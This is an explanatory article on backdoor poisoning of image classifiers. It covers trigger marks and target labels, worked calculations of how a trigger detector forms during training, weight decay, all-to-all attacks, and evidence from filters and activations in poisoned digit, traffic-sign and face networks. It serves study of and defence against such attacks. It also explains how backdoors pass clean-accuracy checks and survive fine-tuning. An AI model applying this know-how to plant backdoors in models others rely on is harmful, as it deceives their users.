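# How a poisoned image classifier learns to detect a backdoor trigger

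## What a backdoor is and how mislabelled images plant one

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A backdoor is a behaviour that the program learns in training and shows only when a chosen pattern is in the picture. For example, someone takes a 28-by-28-pixel scan of a handwritten 7, turns a few pixels in the bottom right corner white, and labels the picture 1 in the training set. They do the same with a share of the other 7s and leave the rest of the training set unchanged. A neural network trained on this mixture classifies ordinary handwriting about as well as any other network, and it labels an unmarked 7 as 7. But it labels a 7 with the white pixels in the corner as 1, even if that picture was not in the training set. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019) trained networks of this kind on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten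 digits, in *BadNets*, which they first presented in 2017.

The white pixels are the trigger and 1 is the target label. Poisoning means putting such pictures into the training data. Some papers use "trojan" to mean the same thing as "backdoor". Triggers are often a small logo, stamp or overlaid pattern, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) lists "watermark-based triggers" among the common types. From here on, "watermark" means a visible mark of this kind. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word refers to a way of proving who owns a model.

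### From pixels to a label

The digit network that Gu and colleagues used takes a 28-by-28 picture as 784 numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Its first layer has 16 filters. A filter is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The network lays the grid over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel by the weight on it, and adds up the 25 products and another number, the bias. It then moves the grid by one pixel and repeats the sum. The grid fits at 24 × 24 positions, so each filter produces a 24-by-24 map of sums. A layer that reuses the same weights at every position is called convolutional. Because the weights are reused, a filter whose weights match a backdoor's corner mark gives a high sum wherever the mark sits.

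A step called ReLU then replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged. The result is the filter's activation at that position. Without a step of this kind, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Pooling then shrinks the maps. This network averages each 2-by-2 block into one number, while many others keep the largest of the four. The second layer has 32 filters, each of which takes all 16 maps as input. A second round of pooling then leaves 32 maps of 4 × 4, or 512 numbers.

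The last two layers are fully connected, meaning that every output has its own weight for every input. Position counts again here, since a number from the bottom right of a map has a different weight from one at the top left. The final layer has ten outputs, one per digit. These are the logits, the scores z_0 to z_9, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_9))

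The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

Training uses the cross-entropy loss to measure error. For a picture with label y, the loss is −ln p_y, which is close to zero when p_y, the probability the network gives the label, is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times on small batches of pictures. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit for class k is p_k − 1 if k is the label and p_k otherwise.

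Suppose a half-trained network gives a marked 7 a probability of 0.98 for class 7 and 0.001 for class 1. With the label 7, the loss would be 0.02 and the weights would hardly move. With the false label 1, the loss is 6.9. The derivative is +0.98 at the logit for 7 and −0.999 at the logit for 1, so the next step pushes the logit for 7 down and the logit for 1 up about as hard as a single picture can. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that gradient descent is in general influenced more by inputs the model does badly on, which is why a small number of mislabelled pictures can have a large effect.

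When the network starts to misclassify unmarked 7s, training on their correct labels pushes it back towards classifying them as 7. As Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) observe in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, the network can use only the mark to tell the 7s labelled 1 from the 7s labelled 7. In principle, it could instead memorise each mislabelled image, but then it would still classify new marked 7s as 7, which it does not.

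### Measuring a backdoor

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned training images divided by the total number of training images. This rate depends on whether the poisoned images are added to the clean ones or replace some of them. Gu and colleagues added marked copies to an intact training set. Adding 6,000 copies to 60,000 clean images gives a rate of 9.1 per cent, whereas replacing 6,000 of the clean images with marked ones gives 10 per cent. For some attacks in which all the poisoned images belong to one class, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) calculates the rate within that class only. In a data set of ten equal classes, its rate of 50 per cent would be 5 per cent of all the images.

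Clean accuracy is the share of unmarked test images that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of marked test images that receive the target label. It leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway, since a marked 1 that comes out as 1 proves nothing. If f is the network, T the operation that stamps the mark on a picture x, y the true class and t the target label, then

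attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

This rate can be above zero even when a model has no backdoor. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), models trained only on correct labels still classified 0.1 per cent of marked trucks as deer and 6.1 per cent of marked dogs as cats. The rate for dogs is higher because a clean model already confuses dogs with cats. A success rate of 6 per cent may therefore indicate a weak backdoor or no backdoor, depending on the classes. A low rate also does not guarantee that the network classifies marked images correctly, since a marked 7 that is no longer classified as 1 may be classified as 9. When someone tries to disable a backdoor, it therefore helps to report recovered accuracy as well, which is the share of marked images that receive their true label.

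Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran a small version of the experiment with 8,000 training and 2,000 test digits. They stamped a white 3-by-3 square on some training images and relabelled them as 0. For comparison, they also trained on unmarked images with random wrong labels. Their classifiers were simpler than the network above, but the test works the same way. The table shows their results for logistic regression, converted from proportions to counts. Logistic regression is in effect a network with no layers between the pixels and the logits.

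| Training set | Correct answers on 2,000 unmarked test images | Marked digits 1–9 that receive the label 0 (of about 1,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,801 | not reported |
| 10% with random wrong labels | 1,718 | not reported |
| 10% with the mark and the label 0 | 1,796 | about 1,780 |

Random wrong labels reduced the classifier's correct answers by 83, while the backdoor reduced them by five. A fresh draw of 2,000 test images could easily shift the score by more than five. Clean accuracy is measured only on unmarked images, so it does not show how the classifier answers marked ones. A larger test set would not reveal the backdoor unless some of its images carried the mark, and the person running the test does not know what the mark is.

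A backdoor sometimes lowers accuracy on clean images. The largest drop across the 18 backdoor conditions that Khan and Abusaqer tried was from 76.7 to 73.4 per cent, in a linear classifier for pictures of clothing with 20 per cent poisoning. But noticing such a drop requires a second classifier trained on clean data, and a user who has downloaded a finished model often doesn't have one.

### One target or many, false labels or correct ones

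In the opening example, only the 7s change their label. An all-to-one attack gives marked images from all other classes a single target label, as Khan and Abusaqer did with 0. In an all-to-all attack, each marked image gets the label of the next class, so a marked 3 is labelled 4 and a marked 4 is labelled 5. The success rate is then the share of marked images, across all classes, that the classifier gives the shifted label.

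In the all-to-one attack, the network only has to detect the mark and raise one logit above the others, whatever the digit is. In the all-to-all attack, it still has to recognise the digit when the mark is present, but then give a different answer from its usual one. To do this, it must somewhere combine the presence of the mark with the identity of the digit.

Anyone who looks through the training set can spot a false label, such as a 7 labelled 1. In correct-label poisoning (most of the literature says "clean-label"), the attacker marks only images that belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. This removes most of the pressure to tie the mark to the label, because a marked picture of a bird with the label "bird" already has a low loss because of the bird. Turner and colleagues found the plain version of this attack ineffective. Even at 25 per cent poisoning, only one class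 exceeded 50 per cent attack success. The attack worked once they altered the images to make their content harder to classify.

Barni and colleagues had more success with digits, using a faint brightness gradient across the whole picture. With 4 as the target, the success rate rose from 23 to 69 per cent as the share of marked 4s went from 20 to 40 per cent. They note that the share must be high enough to make the pattern sufficient for the target label, but not so high that the pattern becomes necessary, because the network would then fail on unmarked 4s. They also describe their shares as much larger than the 1 to 4 per cent with which false-label attacks succeed. Some of that difference may come from how the shares are calculated, since 40 per cent of the images of one digit is only about 4 per cent of all the training images.

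### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Small changes to a picture can also make an unpoisoned network give wrong answers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a trained network and searched for a barely perceptible perturbation that maximised its prediction error. The altered pictures are called adversarial examples, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The attacker computes these perturbations to suit a network that is already trained, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the pattern before training, which then fits the network to it.

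*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) gives a second way to tell a backdoor trigger from an adversarial perturbation: the perturbation is usually made for one input, while the trigger works on any. This test is less reliable than timing, because the same review also mentions universal adversarial patches, single patterns that mislead a network on many different inputs.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows how little adversarial examples depend on training data. It proves that, for an untrained convolutional network with random weights and two possible answers, one gradient step on the input flips the answer with a probability of at least 95 per cent. For an input of d numbers, most of them not close to zero, the size of the step is on the order of 1/√d of the input's length as a vector, or about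 a hundredth for 10,000 numbers, up to a constant factor. The proof covers smooth relatives of ReLU but not ReLU itself, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result extends to it. An arbitrary white square in the corner does not have this effect on an unpoisoned network. This suggests a simple control for any backdoor experiment, which is to stamp the same mark on images and feed them to a cleanly trained network.

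### Who could plant one

Guo and colleagues sort attackers by how much of the training they control. A data supplier controls the least. The supplier can slip marked images into a collection that someone else will train on, and may or may not be able to influence the labels. This doesn't require a contract. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. In this case, the party that does the training can at least inspect the images first.

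An outside trainer, such as a cloud company to which a user sends a network design, controls the data, the labels, the loss and every setting, and sends back a set of weights. In the scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, the user accepts the weights if they reach an agreed accuracy on a private set of clean images, but a backdoored network can pass this check. The publisher of a pre-trained model has much the same control over what others download. Users commonly retrain such a model, or only its last layers, for their own task, and a backdoor can survive this. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists other ways to plant a backdoor besides poisoning images, including malicious code in the training software and direct changes to a model's weights.

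There is little evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. NIST considers poisoning of any kind difficult in practice because it requires control over the training process. The real cases it documents involved a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service. None of these was an image classifier, and all of them kept learning from data that outsiders submitted.

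## A trigger detector worked through with numbers

A detector small enough to check by hand shows how a few weights can tie a mark to a label. The one below is an illustration. Its weights make the sums easy and do not come from a trained network. The trigger is a 3-by-3 pattern in the bottom right corner of a digit, with bright cells (1) at its four corners and centre and dark cells (0) elsewhere. The filter has +1 wherever the trigger is bright and −1 wherever it is dark:

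```
trigger        filter
1  0  1        +1  −1  +1
0  1  0        −1  +1  −1
1  0  1        +1  −1  +1
```

### Building the detector by hand

On the trigger, the five bright cells add 5 and the dark cells add nothing, so the sum is 5. On a solid white patch, the same five cells add 5 but the other four subtract 4, which leaves 1. A blank patch gives 0. A bias of −3 turns these sums into 2, −2 and −3, so after ReLU the filter's activation is 2 on the trigger and 0 on the other two patches.

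The −1 weights separate the trigger from solid white, which would otherwise also score 5. The bias sets how close a match must be before the filter responds.

| Patch under the filter | Sum | With bias −3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Trigger with one bright cell missing | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger at half brightness | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Solid white | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | −3 | 0 |
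| Crossing of an 8, with grey (0.3) in the four dark cells | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last row is a false alarm, caused by two strokes crossing diagonally in the middle of a handwritten 8. Thin strokes light up the corners and centre of a 3-by-3 patch, while thick strokes fill the whole patch and the sum falls towards 1. A bias of −4 would stop the filter responding to the crossing in the table, but a crossing exactly one pixel wide would be identical to the trigger, so no filter of this size could distinguish them.

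The network can use position to tell the trigger from a similar pattern within a digit. A 3-by-3 filter fits at 26 × 26 positions on a 28-by-28 picture, so it produces 676 numbers, and a fully connected layer has a separate weight for each. Suppose the weight from the bottom right position to the target logit is w and the other 675 weights are zero. Then a crossing in the middle of an 8 has no effect on the target logit. Nor does any other part of an unmarked digit, because, as Gu and colleagues verified for MNIST, the bottom right corner is always dark in unmarked pictures. This also works with pooling. If the network averaged each 2-by-2 block, as Gu and colleagues' network does, the activation of 2 would shrink to 0.5, and a weight four times as large would make up for it.

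The mark now adds 2w to the target logit. Suppose there are only two classes and, before this addition, the true class's logit is 12 higher than the target's. The target then has a probability of about 6 in a million. The two logits are equal when 2w = 12, or w = 6. At w = 7 the target's logit is 2 higher, and its probability is 88 per cent. On an unmarked digit the detector outputs zero, so the logits don't change, however large w is.

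In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) showed that this also works at full scale. They set weights directly in already trained networks, without any poisoned images, and reached attack success rates of at least 96 per cent on four data sets. A path from the trigger pixels to the output is therefore enough for a backdoor, however it was created.

### Training the connection

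Gradient descent on the poisoned data has to produce such a path. Suppose first that the filter is already in place, w starts at 0, and nothing else in the network changes, so the true class keeps its lead of 12. Let p be the probability the network assigns to the target label on a marked image. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target logit is p − 1, and that logit includes w times the activation, so each marked image increases w in proportion to activation × (1 − p).

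With a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 100 images and 1 per cent poisoning, a batch contains one marked image on average. The gradient is an average over the batch, so

rise in w per step = 0.1 × (1/100) × 2 × (1 − p) = 0.002 × (1 − p)

and, with two competing logits,

1 − p = 1 / (1 + e^(2w − 12))

At the start, 1 − p is almost exactly 1 and w rises by 0.002 per step. At that pace it would take 3,000 steps to reach 6. But the push weakens as the target becomes more probable. The number of steps needed to cross a short stretch of w is its length divided by the rise per step, and adding up all the stretches gives

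steps to the tie = 500 × ∫₀⁶ (1 + e^(2w − 12)) dw ≈ 500 × (6 + 0.5) = 3,250

So the slowdown costs 250 steps. The 3,250 steps use 325,000 images, or 5.4 passes over a training set of 60,000. The same integral with other upper limits gives the rest of the curve:

| w | Probability of the target label on a marked image | Loss on a marked image | Steps | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006% | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |
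| 5 | 12% | 2.1 | 2,530 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.69 | 3,250 | 5.4 |
| 7 | 88% | 0.13 | 5,350 | 8.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.02 | 17,650 | 29.4 |

The network's prediction for a marked image changes soon after step 3,250, and most of the later training only increases its confidence in the new prediction. In a real data set, the true class's lead differs from image to image. If the true class leads by only 8, the prediction for the marked digit changes when w passes 4. The attack success rate therefore rises gradually.

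A lead of 12 is large, typical of a network that has already learned the digits well. If training starts from scratch, the leads are small at first. With a lead of 2, the tie comes at w = 1, after about 720 steps or 1.2 passes. Raising the poisoning rate to 10 per cent puts ten marked images in each batch and cuts the 3,250 steps to 325, about half a pass.

Measurements on larger networks give times of the same order. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with nine attacks. For six of them, the training loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean images fell more steadily. The loss on poisoned images also fell faster at higher poisoning rates. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports the same pattern in most cases, with exceptions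 for the patch attack of Gu and colleagues. In those exceptions, the loss on marked training images was no lower than on clean ones, even though the attack success rate on test images was well above clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues also had to change the step size and the batch size in some of their digit experiments before the training error converged. The step count above therefore shows which quantities matter but would be a poor forecast for any particular network.

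### Why clean images do not push back

The batch contains 99 unmarked images for every marked one, but the unmarked images contribute nothing to the change in w. For an unmarked image of another class, the derivative of the loss with respect to the target logit is p. The derivative with respect to w is p times the activation, which is zero. In this example, a lower poisoning rate therefore delays the backdoor but cannot prevent it.

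The filter's weights also receive no gradient from positions where the sum is negative, because ReLU outputs zero there and a small change in the weights leaves the output at zero.

This also explains why training a network a little further on clean data (fine-tuning) may fail to remove a backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, point out that neurons which are silent on clean inputs get gradients close to zero, so they stay largely unchanged. *BAN* (2024) also gives the reason that clean data do not activate the backdoor. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three backdoored networks using only clean data. Attack success fell from 77 to 43.5 per cent in a network that recognises spoken digits and from 100 per cent to zero in one that recognises faces. In a network for traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted as a success, it fell from 99.1 to 92.1 per cent.

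The face result shows that the argument applies only to the weights into and out of a detector that is completely inactive on clean images. Clean images still train every part that the backdoor shares with the normal task, and they can increase the lead that the mark has to overcome. That increase is tiny in the worked example, because an unmarked digit with a lead of 12 has a loss of about 0.000006 and hardly changes any weight.

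A detector also doesn't have to be completely inactive on clean images. Suppose that the network ignored position, so that the crossing of an 8 reached the target logit with an activation of 0.8. At w = 6, this would add 4.8 to the target logit of an unmarked 8 and reduce the lead from 12 to 7.2. The 8 would now push w down in proportion to 0.8 × p, but p is only about 0.0007 at that lead. Even if a tenth of all training images were 8s with such a crossing, their combined push would be about 170 times weaker than that of the marked images, which make up 1 per cent. Clean images push w down noticeably only when the detector brings them close to a wrong answer.

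### When the filter is learned too

So far we have assumed that the filter is correct from the start. In real training it begins as small random numbers, and the gradient has to shape it at the same time as w. The derivative with respect to a filter weight is the derivative at the target logit, times w, times the brightness of the pixel under that weight. The filter and w therefore each change at a rate that depends on the other's current value.

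To see the effect, keep the bias at zero and let s be the sum of the five filter weights on the bright cells. The mark then adds w × s to the target logit. With the same learning rate, batch size and poisoning rate as before,

rise in w per step = 0.001 × s × (1 − p)

rise in s per step = 0.005 × w × (1 − p)

The factor of 5 comes from s being the sum of five weights, each of which rises by 0.001 × w × (1 − p). If w starts at 0.1 and s at 0.22, both grow by about 0.22 per cent per step. The increases are small at first, because there is hardly any detector to strengthen, and then get larger. The logits tie after about 1,430 steps, or 2.4 passes, with w at 2.3 and s at 5.2. This is less than half the time w needed alone, because the growth is exponential and both factors contribute. Starting values ten times smaller delay the tie by only about 1,030 steps.

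Some filters never start learning the trigger because their initial random weights give a negative sum on it. ReLU then outputs zero, and the marked images cannot change these filters through that position. A layer with 16 filters will usually have several that start with a positive sum.

The learned filter also differs from the one built by hand. Where a trigger cell is dark, the pixel is 0, so the derivative for that weight is 0. Marked images therefore never change the four weights that are −1 in the hand-built filter, and the corners of unmarked digits are too dark to change them either. With only this training, a solid white square in the corner would set off the backdoor about as well as the trigger does. In a real convolutional layer, though, the same filter also passes over the strokes in the rest of the picture, so clean digits help to shape it too.

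A network that can adapt its features has an advantage over one that can only reweight fixed features. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives this advantage exactly for a model with a single adjustable nonlinear unit. The unit's strength stays at zero when the model is trained on clean data, but becomes nonzero when the data are poisoned, and the unit then acts as a trigger detector. Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to the square of the poisoning rate.

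Two more simplifications affect the count. The first is leaving out the detector's connections to the other logits. A marked 7 with the label 1 pushes w up and also pushes the detector's connection to the logit for 7 down. If the marked images come equally from the nine other digits, including these connections shortens the original 3,250 steps by about a tenth. The second is leaving out weight decay, which increases the number of steps.

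### Weight decay

Weight decay is a common training setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If λ is its strength, each step subtracts 0.1 × λ × w from w. This happens whether or not the batch contains a marked image. With the filter fixed again and w learning alone, w stops rising when the shrinkage equals the push from the marked images:

λ × w = 0.02 × (1 − p)

At the tie, w is 6 and 1 − p is one half, so w can grow past 6 only if λ is below 0.01/6, or about 0.0017. A typical λ of 0.0005 slows the backdoor but doesn't stop it. The tie comes after about 3,600 steps instead of 3,250, and w settles near 6.8, where a marked image gets the target label with a probability of 83 per cent. With a λ of 0.005, w stops growing at 3.9. The mark then adds only 7.9 to the target logit, so an image with a lead of 12 keeps its true label.

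The push from the marked images is proportional to the poisoning rate, while weight decay shrinks the weights regardless of that rate. At 0.1 per cent poisoning, the limit on λ falls to 0.00017, and the typical strength of weight decay is enough to block the backdoor. Without weight decay, the same poisoning would have succeeded after ten times as many steps. However, weight decay also shrinks the weights that give the true class its lead, which the example keeps at 12, so the real limit will be less strict than the one calculated here.

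Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) tested the effect in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, using classifiers simple enough to analyse, including linear ones that separate 7s from 1s. They put a random 3-by-3 patch in the lower right corner of some training images and penalised large weights, which amounts to weight decay in plain gradient descent. Then they counted the marked images more and more heavily in the training loss and measured how quickly the loss on marked test images fell. The loss fell slowly when the penalty was strong. With some settings, the classifier was accurate on clean images but the backdoor failed. In a linear classifier that learned the backdoor, the weights had grown where the patch was. These weights do what the filter and w do together in the worked example.

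### Why an added constant cannot shift every class

The detector adds the same amount to the target logit whatever the digit is, which suits an all-to-one attack. A detector trained only on marked 7s with the label 1 would therefore also tend to make the classifier label a marked 3 as a 1, because no marked training image has a different label.

In an all-to-all attack, the shift runs in a circle, since a marked 9 has to become a 0. Suppose the detector connects to every logit, so the mark adds a constant c_0 to the logit for 0, c_1 to the logit for 1, and so on up to c_9. These constants can have any size and either sign but do not depend on the digit in the picture, and no choice of them produces the attack.

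To prove it, take a picture of a 0 that the network classifies correctly without the mark. Then z_0 > z_1. With the mark, the network must answer 1, so the new logit for 1 must exceed the new logit for 0:

z_1 + c_1 > z_0 + c_0

Rearranged, this is

c_1 − c_0 > z_0 − z_1 > 0

so c_1 must be larger than c_0. A picture of a 1 shows in the same way that c_2 must be larger than c_1, and a picture of a 9 that c_0 must be larger than c_9. Put together, the ten conditions are

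c_0 < c_1 < c_2 < … < c_9 < c_0

and no number is smaller than itself. If every lead is 12, the constants would have to rise by more than 12 at each of ten steps and still end where they began.

The contradiction arises if the network classifies at least one picture from each class correctly without the mark and shifts that same picture correctly with it. A purely additive detector must therefore fail completely in at least one class. It does much worse if, as in the example, the nine wrong logits are equal before the mark appears. Every marked image that changes its label then goes to the class with the largest constant, which is the intended label only for the digit just before that class.

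The proof applies directly to logistic regression and other linear classifiers. The corner of an unmarked digit is always dark, so stamping the mark there changes the same pixels by the same amounts in every picture. In a linear classifier, this changes each logit by a fixed amount. A single mark therefore cannot swap even two classes, because classifying 7s as 1s would require c_1 > c_7 and classifying 1s as 7s would require c_7 > c_1. Cinà and colleagues used a separate trigger for each original class in their experiments because their linear models could not associate one trigger with two different classes.

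The convolutional network that Gu and colleagues trained did not have this limitation. In their all-to-all attack with a single mark, it gave the shifted label to all but 0.56 per cent of marked test digits, and in the worst class it missed 0.99 per cent. Its response to the mark must therefore have depended on the digit. They describe a design that would produce this behaviour using two copies of the digit network, the second with shifted labels, and a third network that detects the mark and chooses between their outputs. Their experiment shows that a single network of the ordinary size can do the same.

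It may not need anything as large as a second copy. Suppose that an earlier layer supplies a number d, which is 1 if the digit is a 3 and 0 otherwise, and a number m, which is 1 if the mark is present and 0 otherwise. A neuron with weights of 2 on both and a bias of −2 then computes

ReLU(2d + 2m − 2)

The neuron outputs 2 for a marked 3 and 0 in the other three cases. Connecting it to the logit for 4 with a weight above 6 makes the network classify a marked 3 as a 4, and leaves the classification of unmarked 3s and all other digits unchanged. Ten such neurons, one per digit, are enough for the whole attack, and the first fully connected layer in the network of Gu and colleagues has 512 neurons. ReLU is essential because without it the neuron would output 2d + 2m − 2, and the mark would again add the same amount for every digit.

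Such a circuit takes longer to learn from the same poison, because only marked 3s activate the neuron for 3, and each of the ten connections is trained on a tenth of the marked images. If the neurons are already in place and the lead is 12, the tie comes after about 32,500 steps at 1 per cent poisoning, or 54 passes over the training set. At 10 per cent, it comes after 3,250 steps, the same as in the all-to-one case at 1 per cent. Gu and colleagues report that their digit attack still succeeds at 10 per cent poisoning.

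## What is visible in the filters and activations of poisoned networks

Anyone who has a network's weights can display its filters as small pictures and record every neuron's activation on marked and unmarked images. If training produces something like the hand-built detector, this search should reveal a filter shaped like the trigger, or a neuron that is active only on marked images. Gu and colleagues looked for both in the networks they had poisoned.

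### Error rates in the digit experiment

Gu and colleagues' digit network has convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters, and it classifies 99.5 per cent of test images correctly when trained on clean digits. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel near the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. In a single-target attack, copies of one digit that carry the trigger are relabelled as another digit, for example 1s as 5s. They tried this attack on all 90 ordered pairs of different digits (10 × 9), and also ran the all-to-all attack.

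| Network | Error on unmarked digits | Error on marked digits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 0.50% | not applicable |
| 90 single-target attacks, single-pixel trigger | 0.45% to 0.67% | at most 0.09% |
| All-to-all attack | 0.48% | 0.56% |

In the last column, an error is any answer other than the planted label, so a low figure means that the backdoor works. The 0.09 per cent is for the attack that turns 1s into 5s. MNIST's standard test set contains 1,135 images of a 1, so if Gu and colleagues used all of them, 0.09 per cent is a single image. They report a lower error for each of the other 89 attacks. In that case there must have been no errors in those attacks, because no digit has more test images than 1 and a single error would have given a rate at least as high.

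The single-target networks make fewer errors on marked digits than on unmarked ones. A detector that adds a large constant to one logit would have this effect. A badly written 1 that the network might otherwise mistake for a 7 is still classified as a 5, because the mark outweighs the rest of the image.

In the all-to-all attack, the error rates with and without the mark are about the same, and 9 is the worst class in both cases, at 0.99 per cent. This fits the earlier argument that the network still has to recognise the digit in this attack, since a digit that it misreads without the mark is likely to lead to an error with the mark too.

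### Pictures of the first-layer filters

The 25 weights of a first-layer filter can be drawn as a 5-by-5 picture, with one shade of grey per weight. Gu and colleagues drew the filters of two all-to-all networks, one for each trigger, and highlighted those that appeared dedicated to detecting the trigger. They took these filters as a sign that deeper layers would also represent the trigger in only a few neurons.

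Gu and colleagues judged this by eye. They did not report how strongly the highlighted filters respond to the mark or to ordinary strokes, and did not show a clean network's filters for comparison. They also showed no filters from the 90 single-target attacks, where the network has an easier task and might solve it differently.

The single-pixel trigger shows how a picture of a filter can mislead. Suppose that a filter has a weight of 1 in the centre and 0 everywhere else. On a lone bright pixel it gives a sum of 1, so it detects the trigger. But it also gives 1 along every stroke of every digit, because all it does is copy the picture. Now change the 24 outer weights to −0.25. The lone pixel still gives 1, while a stroke one pixel wide that runs right across the patch covers four of the outer cells and gives

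1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0

Only the second filter distinguishes the trigger from a stroke. However, plotting software often draws each filter's smallest weight as black and its largest as white, which makes the two filters look identical. Telling them apart requires printing the weights or measuring the activations.

Feature maximisation, another way to inspect a filter, searches for the input that makes the filter most active. It starts from a grey or random picture, calculates how a slight change in each pixel would change the filter's sum, adjusts the pixels to raise the sum, and repeats. For the hand-built filter, the derivative for each pixel is the weight above it, so pixels under a weight of +1 rise to white, pixels under −1 fall to black, and the trigger appears. A filter trained only by marked images would give a less exact picture. Its weights over the trigger's dark cells would still have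 their small random starting values, so those cells would drift slowly towards black or white by chance.

*AutoAdminsteredAntidotes*, a small project published without peer review, trained a simple convolutional network on a version of the MNIST digit dataset in which some images carried a watermark and a changed label. It traced the watermark's path through the network by feature maximisation and by ablation, which means switching off parts of a network to see what depends on them. The project page describes this procedure but gives no measurements, so it shows how to look for a path but adds no evidence about how many filters the path contains.

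### A traffic-sign network without visible trigger filters

Gu and colleagues repeated their search in a larger network, which finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The network has five convolutional layers, the last with 256 filters, followed by fully connected layers that classify the signs. The training data contained 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note stuck on the sign.

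In the single-target version, marked stop signs received the label "speed limit". The three triggers succeeded on 90.3, 94.2 and 93.7 per cent of marked stop signs. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for a clean network. Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

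In another version, each marked sign received a random wrong label. The resulting network correctly classified only 1.3 per cent of signs marked with the yellow square, while a clean network correctly classified 82.0 per cent of such signs. A network that could not distinguish the three classes would still be right about a third of the time. To be wrong this often, the poisoned network must use the sign's true class to avoid choosing it.

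Accuracy on marked signs was below 2 per cent in all three classes. An added constant could not cause this, because images from whichever class received the largest constant would still be classified correctly. An added constant cannot produce an all-to-all attack for much the same reason.

The early filters of the traffic-sign networks showed nothing comparable to the highlighted digit filters. Gu and colleagues believe this is partly because signs and the marks on them appear at many scales and angles. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that early layers usually respond to edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into more complex shapes. They suggest that the network might build its trigger detector in the same way.

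The paper does not report a test of this explanation. One could train one network with a mark of fixed size and position and another with a mark that varies, then compare their filters. The part about angles also fits poorly with the poisoned images, in which each mark was scaled to the size of the sign but not adjusted for the sign's angle, because the data set did not readily provide that information. A simpler explanation is that the network may not have needed new filters in its first layer, because a yellow square consists of a yellow area and straight edges, and filters for colour and edges are also useful for ordinary traffic signs.

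The last convolutional layer gave a clearer result. For the network trained with random wrong labels, Gu and colleagues calculated the difference between each neuron's average activation on unmarked images and on marked ones. Three groups of neurons stood out. The researchers describe these neurons as active if and only if the mark is present, and the layer's other neurons as unaffected by it.

If this description is accurate, the network still represents the mark and the sign separately at this point. It would then combine them in the fully connected layers that follow, where a neuron could respond to a marked stop sign but not to a marked warning sign. However, average activations cannot establish the "if and only if" claim. A neuron with a high average on marked images may be very active on half of them and inactive on the rest, and one whose average does not change may become more active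 on marked stop signs and less active on marked warning signs. Ruling out these possibilities would require activations for individual images.

After Gu and colleagues retrained the network to classify Swedish signs, the same three groups of neurons were also active on Swedish signs with the mark. The researchers retrained only the fully connected layers, so the convolutional weights, which determine these activations, did not change. The result still shows that the neurons respond to the mark on signs that were not in the original training data. The next section describes the effect of amplifying these neurons, which is better evidence of what they do.

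### One neuron or several

The worked example used one filter and one connection to keep the calculation simple. A trained network can use several filters to detect the mark, because several usually start with a positive sum on it and training on marked images can strengthen more than one of them. Four neurons that each add 3.5 to the target logit have the same effect on it as one neuron that adds 14.

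In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) trained eight backdoored face-recognition networks, each with a different trigger. The triggers were changes to the face itself, such as a natural smile or a photo app's makeup effect. They plotted the activations in the penultimate layer, just before the logits, and found that several neurons peaked at once in all eight networks when the trigger was present. *FaceHack* also cites work by others in which a trigger made of a red circle and a yellow square produced two neurons responsible for the backdoor.

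A smile changes many parts of a picture, and differently for each person, so we would expect several neurons to respond to it. The result does not show that a fixed white square in the corner would also activate several. Some of the peaks may also have little to do with detecting the trigger. Neurons in the penultimate layer that raise the logit for person A are active whenever the network classifies a picture as person A, whether because of A's face or a trigger. Finding the neurons that respond to the trigger itself would require subtracting the activity that ordinary pictures of A produce.

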